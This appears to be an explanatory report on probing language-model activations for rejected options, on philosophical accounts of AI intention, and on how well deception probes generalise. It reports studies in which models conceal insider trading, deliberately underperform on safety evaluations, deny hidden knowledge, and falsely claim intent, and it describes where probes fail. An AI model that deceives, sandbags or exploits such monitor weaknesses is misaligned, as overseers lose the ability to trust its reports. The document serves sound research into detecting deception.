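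The failed test could mean that the information was missing from the activation or that the probe couldn't read it. To find out which, Sion tried the same type of probe on something easier, the first state on the chosen path, which is *mip* in the example. The prompt states that A leads to *mip*, but the probe did no better than chance. Simpler linear probes could read other facts from Gemma's activations, including its choice of A or B, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, so the main problem was with the names.

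The earlier probe represented each name by its average input embedding, which is the same wherever the name appears in the maze. Sion replaced this with the activation at the point where the model reads the name in the rules. The new probe identified the first state on the chosen path with about 96% accuracy. In 69% of maze pairs, it also identified the target, the second state on the rejected path, in both mazes.

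The large apparent improvement over 2% doesn't show that the probe detected anything about the rejected path. In the example, only two states, *tev* and *lun*, are two steps from the start. The activations for the names contain information about each state's branch and depth, so a probe can learn which two names belong to that step. The activation before the answer contains the information that the model is choosing A. A probe that combines these facts can recognise *tev* as the second state on the chosen path and identify *lun* by elimination.

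Sion tested this by predicting the chosen state and then selecting the other one. This succeeded in 0.818 of pairs, compared with 0.688 for the probe that looked for the rejected state. In this task, the chosen state always determines the rejected one, so a probe's accuracy can't show whether it detects the rejected state itself or infers it from the chosen one. The better score for elimination doesn't prove that the probe worked that way, or that the model stores *lun* only as "the one that isn't *tev*". A larger sample would have the same problem. Sion had prepared a new preregistered test of the improved probe but called it off.

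A control can rule out a shortcut only if it can use it. The preregistered test had included an elimination baseline, but Sion had built it from the same kind of probe, which could barely recognise the names. The baseline could therefore hardly have eliminated anything, and it scored only about 0.020.

Elimination was less of a problem for Kay and colleagues because they could establish separately what their cells represented. A cell that fires when the rat is in the left arm also fired while the rat was still in the central corridor. Sion's probe was trained on labels that marked the rejected state, so it could have learned any rule that produced those labels. The purchasing model would pose the same difficulty if it had only two suppliers to choose from. With a third supplier, knowing that the model chose A would not determine whether a probe for, say, the runner-up should output B or C.

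### Paired mazes with unchanged inputs

Sion's repaired design also gives the rejected path two possible answers. Suppose *kor* now leads to both *lun* and *pem*. In the first maze of a pair, the rules include "*lun* leads to *sab*" and "*pem* leads to *rud*", where *sab* leads on to a reward and *rud* to a dead end. In the second maze, *lun* and *pem* swap places in those two rules. The right answer changes from *lun* to *pem*, but the best opening move, the chosen path and the set of names stay the same.

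The order of the rules also matters. Sion placed the rules that lead to *lun* and *pem* before the two that differ. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so the activations for those names can't reflect the change. Sion confirmed that they were bit-for-bit identical in all 1,000 pairs checked.

Now consider any decoder that sees only the model's choice and these activations for the names. Its inputs are the same in both mazes, so it must give the same answer twice, and it can be right at most once. Its accuracy per maze therefore can't exceed 0.5. Randomising doesn't help. If it answers *lun* with probability q and *pem* otherwise, its expected accuracy is

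[q + (1 − q)] / 2 = 0.5

A probe that also reads the activation before the answer could be more accurate, because that activation comes after the rules that differ. Any extra accuracy would have to come from that activation, and elimination based on the chosen path could not explain it. But the design rules out only explanations of this kind. The full prompts still differ, and the model could have encoded that difference without computing what would happen if it chose B.

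The mazes needed other repairs. In early versions, the dead ends were shorter, so a probe could find the right continuation from how often names appeared in the rules. Sion lengthened the dead ends until the counts matched.

### What counts as chance

Sion first planned to count a success only when the probe was right in both mazes of a pair, and to treat 0.25 as chance. That figure assumes that the two guesses are independent, each with a one-half chance of being right, but they may not be independent. A decoder might respond to some difference between the prompts that has no consistent relation to the right answer, and so give opposite answers in the two mazes. Because the right answers are also opposite, it would be either right in both or wrong in both, and by chance it would be right in both half the time.

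| How an uninformed decoder answers | Right in both mazes | Accuracy per maze |
|---|---|---|
| Same name in both mazes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent guesses | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Opposite names in the two mazes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sion simulated a decoder that always gave opposite answers, and every simulation counted as a discovery under the original rule. Sion switched to accuracy per maze, which is 0.5 in all three cases, before collecting the activations for this experiment.

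The significance test changed too. The mazes came in families of variants, so Sion calculated how far the average accuracy in each family was above or below 0.5. If the probe has no information, positive and negative differences are equally likely. Flipping their signs at random many times therefore shows how often chance would produce a result as good as the real one. In simulations where the probe had no information, this test gave false positives 2.2 to 2.5% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%.

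### Positive controls and the result

A positive control is a test that a working instrument should pass. For this control, Sion required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. In the first run, its accuracy was 0.399. Its accuracy on the rejected path was 0.479, about what guessing would give, but Sion treated this as inconclusive because the probe had also missed information that should have been easy to find.

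Sion then generated more mazes and chose the layer by how well the probe did on the positive control, without looking at the result for the rejected path. On 200 new families, the probe passed this control and a second one, which required finding the continuation of the chosen path.

| What the probe had to find | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen path | 0.886 | 0.855–0.915 |
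| Continuation of the chosen path | 0.756 | 0.720–0.795 |
| Continuation of the rejected path, names read before the rules that differ | 0.521 | 0.480–0.557 |
| Continuation of the rejected path, names read after the rules that differ | 0.703 | 0.648–0.758 |

The third row is the main comparison. The probe did slightly better than 0.5 on the rejected path, but a result at least this good would occur by chance about 18% of the time (p = 0.18).

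In the last row, the activations for the names could reflect the rules that differed, and the probe did much better. A decoder using only the names' activations scored 0.445, so the probe seems to have needed both those and the activation before the answer. This is some evidence that information about the rejected path was available in the network, but it doesn't show that the model had gathered that information in the final activation, just before it chose. Sion compared the decoders only after seeing the main results, and had not trained the simpler ones for this condition.

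The controls are not perfectly matched to the main test either. The score of 0.756 for the chosen path includes mazes in which the names' activations could help. In the 26 families where those activations were identical, the probe still reached 0.712, with a wide interval of 0.596 to 0.827. This suggests that Gemma keeps the path it takes more accessible than the path it rejects, which would make sense if Gemma never needed to follow the rejected path. But Sion selected these families after the fact and controlled rule order less strictly for the chosen path, so the asymmetry needs its own experiment.

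### Failing to detect is not showing absence

A failed probe shows even less than a successful one, because a different type of probe, or one at a different layer or position, might have succeeded. For example, the first version of Sion's probe could not even find *mip*.

Positive controls make a probe's failure more informative, but only when the control and the target are similar kinds of information. A probe that can read the chosen path might still miss the rejected one if the model stores it in a different form. For example, the model might represent the rejected path as "worth 4 points" and drop the names of the states along it. It would then have considered B in the way that matters for the choice, but a probe for *lun* would find nothing.

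Sample size limits the conclusion too. The interval of 0.480 to 0.557 makes a large effect unlikely for this probe under these conditions, but a small one is still possible. Sion estimated that if the true accuracy were about 0.52, a new test with 600 families would detect the effect only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run the test. This decision seems right, since readers would probably have taken another null result as stronger evidence of absence than it was.

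The finding also doesn't extend far beyond the experiment, which used one model, one family of symbolic mazes and one type of probe, applied to a single position. The main analyses used only mazes that Gemma solved, and it solved only about 72% of the mazes in the repaired task. Gemma also had to answer at once, so the experiment provides no evidence about models that write out their reasoning and may compare options as they do so. Only the first test, which used the insensitive probe, was confirmatory. In other tasks, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did find information about correct continuations that the model never wrote.

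### From content to deliberation

If the probe had succeeded in the paired mazes, Sion would have had evidence of what the activations represented, but not of how the model computed it. A driver who knows that a road is closed can reject it without imagining the drive. Similarly, a model could use a stored prediction about where an option leads, or work backwards from the rewards. To study the computation, Sion proposes varying how much search a task demands, while controlling for other differences, and checking whether the activations change accordingly. Comparing layers wouldn't be enough. If a state appears in one layer and its successor in the next, the pattern may look like the sweeps in rats, but layers are successive transformations of an activation and don't correspond to moments in an imagined journey.

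Showing that a representation causally guides a choice requires an intervention. If Gemma rejects B because it represents B's reward as lower, changing that representation so that B appears worth more than A should make it choose B, whereas changing the name of a state along the way should not. As with the suppliers labelled (a) and (b), researchers would also need to check that the intervention didn't just make the letter B more likely. Sion did not attempt such a test. Researchers have come closer to one in rats. Tang and colleagues note that disrupting the fast hippocampal sequences can impair navigation decisions even when the slower representation of space stays intact.

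## What would make an internal state an intention

If researchers showed that a language model represents the options it rejects and that these representations guide its choice, they would have good evidence of a decision. The fifth claim on the ladder is stronger, because an intention has to persist after the choice and shape what the model does next. To test for an intention, researchers need to know which effects to look for, but philosophers don't agree on a definition.

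### Intentions as commitments

Much of the recent work on intention in language models starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account. On this account, intentions help agents who can't work everything out at the moment of acting. Someone who intends to visit Copenhagen next summer can stop comparing destinations and start looking at flights. A desire to visit Copenhagen doesn't settle where to go, because the same person may also want to spend that week in Thailand.

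*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles that intentions play on this view. An agent with an intention has to work out how to achieve it, rules out other intentions that would conflict with it, and keeps track of whether its attempts are succeeding. The agent must also believe that the outcome is possible. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who formalised the account for computer science in 1990, summarised intention as "choice with commitment".

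Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, draws on Bratman to list five conditions. He explains them in *Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* The examples in the table use the purchasing model from earlier sections.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state serves to make the world match its content, whereas a belief serves to match the world | The state leads the model to order from A; it doesn't just record that an order exists |
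| Distant outcomes | The state can concern events far ahead as well as the next step | The model picks A now for a delivery in spring |
| Abstract content | The state can leave details open | The model aims to restock cheaply before it has found a supplier |
| Commitment | The state settles on one option, fits with other intentions and resists reconsideration | The model doesn't reopen the question whenever it sees an advert for B |
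| A place in planning | The state prompts steps towards the outcome and rules out conflicting plans | The model looks for A's order form and declines an exclusive contract with B |

Williams doesn't present this list as a consensus definition. He also suggests that a state can meet the conditions to different degrees, so there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether a model has intentions.

### How two kinds of state measure up

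Williams applied the conditions to function vectors and output features. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as finding antonyms. An output feature promotes a particular output, such as the "rabbit" feature that Anthropic's researchers found active in Claude before it wrote the second line of a couplet. Williams calls the overall result "mixed" in his paper's abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page.

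Both kinds of state have a directive function in a minimal sense, because activating them produces the corresponding behaviour. Some philosophers also require that the state exist partly because producing that behaviour was useful in the past. A heart makes a sound as well as pumping blood, but only pumping is its function, because the past benefits of pumping help explain why hearts exist today. By this standard, a state that helps a model write "rabbit" has that function only if training favoured the state for helping the model write it. Ordinary pretraining may have favoured the "rabbit" feature for predicting other people's rhymes, and its usefulness for writing may be a side effect. The case for a directive function would be stronger if the model had developed the feature through training on its own outputs. Williams concludes that some language models may have directive states in this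 stronger sense while others don't.

The same state may also function differently at different times. While a model processes a long prompt, it computes activations at every position but produces no text until the end. If a "rabbit" feature becomes active halfway through someone else's poem in the prompt, it may function more like a belief about what comes next than an intention.

Williams thinks there is a fairly strong case that language models represent distant outcomes and abstract content. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise his evidence on distance as covering content at least ten tokens ahead. That is much nearer than the outcome of an intention to retire in thirty years, but the condition sets no minimum distance. On abstraction, Todd and colleagues found that function vectors trigger their task in contexts unlike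 the ones they came from. But the vectors that Opiełka and colleagues studied changed with the question format. A vector that mostly represents "give the antonym as a lettered option" is less abstract than the label "antonym" suggests.

The couplets provide most of the evidence on planning. A feature for producing a rhyme activates features for several suitable words, much as an aim leads a person to consider ways of achieving it. The chosen word then influences the rest of the line. Williams finds both results fairly convincing, though the Qwen3 models showed little sign of the second.

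He thinks both kinds of state fall furthest short on commitment. At the end of the first line, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active together, and each has some influence on the words that follow. The model may end the second line with "rabbit" in most runs and with "habit" in others. An intention should settle on one option, while these features only make some options more likely than others. Function vectors don't exclude one another either, since Todd and colleagues could to some extent add them together to trigger new, more complex tasks.

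### Is the second rhyme a fallback plan?

Friedman and Duede object that people keep alternatives in mind too. Someone who plans to take the train may check that there is a later bus, and may choose a station with a bus stop outside. The bus influences how they carry out their plan, but they are still committed to the train. Similarly, "habit" could influence the line because the model is keeping it available in case "rabbit" doesn't work out. Friedman and Duede use this possibility to argue that studying a state in isolation can't settle what it does, and that researchers need to observe behaviour in many contexts. They don't claim that it is the right account of Claude.

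The objection is right that an active alternative doesn't by itself show a lack of commitment. But a fallback plan is for when the first plan fails. The traveller takes the bus if the train is cancelled, not on three days out of ten when the train is running. When Claude ends a line with "habit" in some runs, nothing has prevented it from using "rabbit", so "habit" isn't a fallback in this sense.

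One could answer that this variation comes from outside the network. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate step picks one at random. If that step always picked the most probable word, the same prompt would give the same line every time, but the internal state at the end of the first line would be unchanged. So variation between runs can't show whether that state is a commitment.

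Anthropic's suppression experiment doesn't settle the matter either. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit". A fallback plan would produce this result, but so would competition among several words once the strongest was removed.

The two accounts make different predictions about a third option. Suppose the probabilities for the final word are 70% for "rabbit", 20% for "habit" and 10% for "inhabit". If the words are only competing, removing "rabbit" should leave the other two in about the same ratio, so "habit" would rise to 67% and "inhabit" to 33%. If "habit" is the model's fallback, it should gain much more than its proportionate share, perhaps reaching 95%. A change in the ratio could have other causes, such as "rabbit" having suppressed one of the words more than the other. But if the ratio stayed the same across many couplets, there would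 be little reason to call the second word a plan.

A poet who has thought of three rhymes but hasn't started the line may not have formed an intention yet. If a model also commits only partway through the line, one candidate rhyme should begin to control the wording at that point while the others lose their influence. Researchers would have to distinguish this from the effect of the words already written. After "His hunger was like a starving", almost any writer would avoid "habit", whether or not they had already committed to "rabbit".

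### Commitment over time

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied commitment over longer stretches by tracking which action a model preferred at successive points in its written reasoning. It placed the commitment at the point after which the preference never changed. The models switched preference 6.0 times on average before that point, which typically came around the middle of the reasoning.

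This definition works only in hindsight, and any finite series of preferences has a last switch. Even a model that chose between two actions by tossing a coin at every check would have one, usually near the end. With 20 checks, the chance that such a model would never switch after the tenth is 1 in 1,024. A commitment point near the middle therefore suggests that the preferences do become stable.

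The content of the reasoning changed too. In 1,004 decisions, 68% of the sentences before the commitment point were about reading the situation, compared with 29% afterwards. This fits Bratman's idea that an intention ends deliberation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that any solver reads the problem first and works on the answer later. We still don't know whether the preference would have resisted a reason to change, since it could have stayed the same only because nothing challenged it. To measure resistance, researchers could insert the same mildly unfavourable fact about an action before and after the commitment point. If the model is committed, the fact should change its choice less often when it comes later, even when the model rated the action equally highly at both points.

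*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tested another part of the account, the claim that an intention stays active until the agent has carried it out. The models wrote code in which each step carried out a sub-goal. At the end of the previous line, the next sub-goal was readable about 60% of the time. Three tokens before the model began to implement it, the readout score was above 0.90. The encoding was similar for the same sub-goal in other contexts and programming languages. After the model had carried out the sub-goal, its encoding faded and the encoding of the next sub-goal replaced it. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, whose pending intentions stay highly active until they act on them.

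This is better evidence of an intention than a single early readout, because the state starts and ends when an intention should. But a state that only marks the current step could do the same, like a cook's finger moving down a recipe someone else wrote. An intention should differ from such a marker when a step fails. If the line of code raises an error, the marker might move on to the next step, while an intention should stay active and lead to another attempt.

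### What the choice is for

Bratman's conditions concern how an intention behaves over time. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Ward and colleagues, starts instead from the reasons for a choice and defines intention in terms of causes and counterfactuals. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as willing to choose something else, had that also secured the outcome.

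Suppose supplier A delivers on time and sends the office manager a gift voucher, while supplier B is late and sends nothing. A costs 4 units and B costs 3. The first version of the purchasing model values punctual delivery at 10 and doesn't care about the voucher, so it values choosing A at 10 − 4 = 6 and choosing B at −3. If U is the value the model assigns to an option, it intends outcome o in choosing A when

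U(B, with o guaranteed) ≥ U(A)

The model switches to B when punctual delivery is guaranteed, because B is then worth 10 − 3 = 7. It stays with A when only the voucher is guaranteed, because B is still worth −3. The model therefore intends the punctual delivery, and the voucher is a side effect, though one it may well foresee.

A second version values the voucher at 10 and punctuality at nothing, and a third values both at 10. All three buy from A, and all three could write the same memo about reliable delivery. They differ in what would make them switch:

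| What the model values | B also delivers on time | B also sends a voucher | B does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual delivery | Switches | Stays with A | Switches |
| The voucher | Stays with A | Switches | Switches |
| Both | Stays with A | Stays with A | Switches |

Testing outcomes one at a time isn't enough, as the last row shows. The third model values A at 16, B with either benefit alone at 7, and B with both at 17. It intends both outcomes, though neither alone would make it choose B. The first model also switches to B when B has both benefits, but the voucher doesn't count as intended because it contributes nothing to the switch.

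Researchers could run the first part of this test by rewriting the prompt. In an activation experiment, they would need to find where the model represents B's delivery date, change only that, and see whether the model switches to B. A change of the same size to the representation of B's voucher should not make the first model switch. Steering the model from A to B would not be enough, because all three versions can be steered.

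That would show which outcome matters to the choice. To show that a further state is the intention to get the goods on time, researchers could delete that state and repeat the test. News of B's punctuality should then have little effect on the choice, but the model should still be able to report both delivery dates correctly. If it can't, the deletion has damaged the model's knowledge and shows nothing about its aims. The steering experiments on tool calls did not separate outcomes in this way, so they don't show what the models were calling the tools for.

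The definition assumes that the system uses a causal model and does so in a robustly optimal way, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. When a model picks A by habit, it will stay with A whatever B offers, and the test correctly finds no intention. But the test would miss the intention of a model that wants punctual delivery and stays with A because it overlooks the sentence about B's dates. The test can also be too easy to pass. A thermostat turns on the heating but would leave it off if sunshine warmed the room, so its behaviour fits the pattern of an intention to warm the room. Few people would accept that it has such an intention, and it has none of the commitment that Bratman describes.

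Ward and colleagues look for choices that change, while Bratman looks for states that resist change. The two approaches are compatible if the end stays fixed while the means vary. A buyer committed to punctual delivery should drop supplier A when supplier B becomes the better way to get it, but shouldn't drop the aim of punctual delivery because B is having a sale. Researchers therefore need to say in advance whether they take the state they have found to represent an end or a means.

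### Whose intention it is

Even a state that passed all these tests might represent someone else's intention. Language models learn by predicting text, and knowing a writer's aims helps predict what the writer will say next. Suppose a model continues a story in which a clerk hides a theft from an auditor. To write the clerk's next line well, the model probably needs to represent that he wants to mislead the auditor. A probe could detect this state, steering it could make the clerk confess, and it could shape several pages of dialogue. The state would then represent an intention to deceive and affect what the model writes, even though the model had no aim of deceiving its reader.

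The wish for praise or criticism that Kwon decoded and steered is the user's, not the model's. It could be decoded several layers before the layer at which it drove the output. One reading is that the model first infers what the user wants and only later, and not reliably, turns this into a way of responding. If so, directions from earlier and later layers could both be labelled "wants praise", even though the earlier one represents the user's wish and the later one determines how the model responds.

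Researchers can distinguish a model's own intention from one it represents in someone else by testing cases where the two conflict. Suppose the user wants praise, but the model follows instructions to give frank criticism. A direction for the user's wish should still indicate praise, while a direction for what the model is about to do should indicate criticism. The same approach would work for deception. If a model translates a swindler's letter faithfully, a direction that tracks deceit in the text should be active, and a direction for the model's own attempt to mislead should not. Training data that contains only the model's own lies can't show which of these a probe has learned.

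An overseer needs to know whether a signal belongs to the assistant or to someone the assistant is writing about. The assistant's words reach the user as advice, and its tool calls take effect in the world, whereas the clerk's lie deceives only the auditor in the story. The assistant could itself be a character that the model has learned to continue, in which case the model may have no intentions of its own to find, but the overseer would still need this distinction.

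### Looser uses of the word

Some researchers use "intention" in a much weaker sense. *Intention Collapse* (2026) applies the term to the internal state that a model has built up before it emits any tokens:

I = f(x, H)

Here x is the input and H stands for other material the model can draw on, such as stored context and retrieved memories. Generating text then "collapses" this state into a single sequence of words and loses most of what it contained. The paper proposes measuring the state's entropy, its effective dimensionality (roughly, how many independent directions it uses) and how well some piece of information Z can be recovered from it.

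This is harmless as a name for whatever comes before the output, and the paper explicitly denies that language models literally think like humans. But every model has such a state before every output, so no experiment could find that the intention was missing. In the purchasing model, the state would include A's price, B's price, the user's name and the language of the prompt. The recoverability measure would show that each of these can be decoded, which is the weakest claim on the ladder, but it can't identify what the model is trying to bring about.

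Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses a narrower notion of intention. It tests whether a model can tell the words it meant to write from words someone else put into its response. The researchers gave the model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked for the first word that came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, "bread", as its answer. When they then asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model typically called the word an accident.

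The model could have worked this out from the text alone, since "bread" is an odd response to a painting. So the researchers repeated the test after inserting a representation of bread into the model's activations before the answer. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The text was the same in both versions, so the different reports must come from the altered activations. This is good evidence that the model uses information about its earlier internal state when it judges whether it meant a word.

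That earlier state needn't have been an intention, though. The researchers inserted the concept of bread, and a concept can be active without any plan to write the word. Someone who had been thinking about lunch might also accept "bread" as their own answer if they found it on their answer sheet. The model could be checking only whether the word fits what was active before, not whether it had settled on that word.

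The model's report in the altered runs is also false, since the researchers supplied both the word and the concept and the model still claimed to have meant the word. The method depends on this error because it reveals what the report is based on. But the error also shows that a model's statement about whether it intended something can be wrong whenever another process has left a matching trace. The researchers warn that conversation alone can't distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best across its experiments, so the ability may improve as models become more capable.

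The couplets would allow a test without any inserted concepts. When random sampling ends a line with "habit" although the model gave "rabbit" a much higher probability, researchers could ask the model whether it meant to write "habit". If its answers track a commitment, it should deny it more often than when "habit" was the most probable word. If it says yes equally often in both cases, its answers probably reflect only that "habit" was among the words it had considered.

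## Intent to deceive: how well probes transfer to new situations

Researchers try to detect deception from activations more often than any other intention. An overseer would need a deception probe to work in situations its training data doesn't cover, such as when a model hides a goal of its own. Several teams have therefore trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on others.

### What counts as deception

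*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false, whatever the model's purpose, so a lie need not be strategic deception. People can also deceive without lying, by saying only true things that leave a false impression.

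Suppose the purchasing model tells its manager that supplier A is the cheapest, when B is cheaper. The same sentence could have at least four explanations:

| Explanation | Does the model believe that B is cheaper? | Is it trying to mislead the manager? |
|---|---|---|
| Error: it misread B's price list | No | No |
| Conditioned response: training rewarded it for praising A, so it calls A the cheapest whenever A comes up | Perhaps | No |
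| Role-play: the manager asked it to play a dishonest salesman | Yes | No |
| Strategic deception: it wants A to get the order and expects the manager to trust its figures | Yes | Yes |

Conditioned responses are the hardest to tell from strategic deception. Smith and colleagues borrow the distinction from research on animals and give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may understand what its owner will believe, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. A similar test for the purchasing model is to tell it that the manager has already seen B's price list. The model should then change its story if it is deceiving strategically, but not if its response is conditioned.

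### A strong first result

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one using simple role-playing scenarios and the other using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same factual statement as its response both times. They ignore the last five tokens, so the probe sees, for example, "The blue whale is the" but not how the sentence ends. It therefore can't learn to detect whether the statement is true, and any difference between the two classes must come from the instruction.

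Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, the model plays a trading bot that has traded on inside information and has to report to its boss. In another, it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test datasets. When the researchers set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat, the probes flagged 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

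This result is much better evidence of a general signal than a high score on the training task. Statements about whales have little in common with a concealed trade, so a probe that learned only the topic or format of its training data should have failed. The false-alarm rate is less reassuring because it was measured on chats that had nothing to do with deception. Honest answers to a suspicious boss might trigger the probe more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such probes promising for future monitoring but not yet good enough for a robust defence.

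The detection rate also depended on how the threshold was calculated. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and matched the published performance only when they copied an apparent mistake in the released code. The original paper describes averaging the scores over each response, then choosing a threshold that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the responses and used their 99th percentile as the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC.

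### Transfer to other kinds of deception

Other teams have found much weaker transfer. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The first dataset has factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, and the second has role-play. The third comes from MASK, a benchmark for detecting answers that contradict what the model otherwise appears to believe. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

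| Training data | Tested on instructed answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Across all four models, the probes scored at least 0.98 on the kind of data they were trained on. Their 24 scores on other datasets average about 0.52, roughly what guessing would give, but vary widely. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the role-play probe scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the two other datasets. Some other probes ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. An overseer could reverse these rankings, but would need labelled examples from the new situation to know when to do so.

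The directions themselves seem to differ between datasets. Kumar tested whether the choice of layer was the problem, since each kind of deception might be easiest to read at a different layer. In the two largest models, retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't help on average.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the contrasting-instructions method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a dataset whose prompts explicitly instruct the model to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations usually separated honest from deceptive responses, but the general probe was using the wrong direction.

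Model size might explain why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got better results with 70 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues offer some support for this. They prompted 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie about trivia, using a wide range of instructions and motives. All four detectors they tested, including a probe of the same type as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', worked better on more capable models. But Kumar found that transfer did not improve steadily with size, and the largest Gemma model had the lowest average across datasets.

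Probes may also detect prompted lies better in more capable models without detecting other lies better. To test this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing at random would score about 0.5. The contrasting-instructions probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained ones.

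The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still usually ranked lies above honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary chat, and it was so poorly suited to this data that an overseer who saw only the alarms would have learned almost nothing.

This failure could come from the training or from the kind of lie. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The probe did badly there too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. They also developed a second probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". It reached 0.85 when the secret was in the prompt, but its median across the trained models was only 0.65, so the training itself seems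 to have caused much of the problem for that probe.

### What the probes detect instead

In Kumar's dataset of instructed answers, the model may have told the truth in 29 to 41% of the cases where it was instructed to lie. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe separated both these cases and the successful lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively. The results for the largest model were similar. If the probe detected lies, it should have given the possibly truthful answers lower scores.

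Kumar concludes that the probe detects an instruction to deceive. This is enough to explain the results without assuming that the model intends to deceive, because a model has to represent an instruction to lie even if it isn't going to follow it. One could still say that the model intends to deceive and sometimes fails, just as a person may set out to lie and blurt out the truth. A probe for such instructions could help an overseer find misuse, but it would have nothing to detect when a model deceives without being told to.

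Other probes seem to detect disobedience. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They also collected truthful answers to the same questions from the default assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the two sets of answers, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could do this just by detecting the prompt that described the character.

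The researchers removed this cue by placing both answers after the character's prompt, so the flat-earther's prompt came before the statement that the Earth is a globe as well as the claim that it is flat. The contrasting-instructions probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the role-play probe's from 0.941 to 0.819. In this version the truthful answer was out of character, so the probes may have been penalising answers that didn't follow the prompt.

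In a further test, the model had to work out 7 + 6 and give its answer in square brackets. The test compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is false but in the right ones. A probe for truth should rank "(13)" higher, but the contrasting-instructions probe scored 0.170 and the role-play probe 0.393. Every earlier probe but one scored below 0.5. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked the characters' false answers as more truthful than the assistant's true ones, so it seems to have been responding to the same cue in reverse.

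Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the contrasting-instructions probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. They told a model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and to protect the company's reputation, even if this meant leaving things out. When they asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The probe may have learned this rule from its training data. When the model is supposed to be dishonest but the inserted statement is true, the response breaks the instruction, and the researchers label it deceptive.

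Truth probes have a related weakness. Lampinen and colleagues (2026), cited by von Klinski and colleagues, found that a model's representations of truth can change greatly over a conversation. A probe trained on single statements may therefore fail late in a long conversation, even if the topic stays the same.

### Can better training data fix this?

If probes learn the wrong cue because their training data is too narrow, broader data should help. Four teams have tried versions of this. The table compares the AUROC with and without each change, and shows what the test data had in common with the training data.

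| Change | Model | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add four writing styles | Gemma 3 27B | Same task in four other styles | 0.921 | 0.983 |
| Try many instruction pairs and keep the best overall | Gemma 2 9B | Ten datasets of other situations | 0.689 | 0.721 |
| Try many instruction pairs and pick the best for each dataset afterwards | Gemma 2 9B | The same ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |
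| Use only directions that look general | Llama 3.1 8B | New situation: concealed insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 |
| Use only directions that look general | Llama 3.1 8B | New situation: deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Add answers that conflict with instructions | Llama 3.3 70B | New characters, but still short factual answers | 0.885 | 0.976 |

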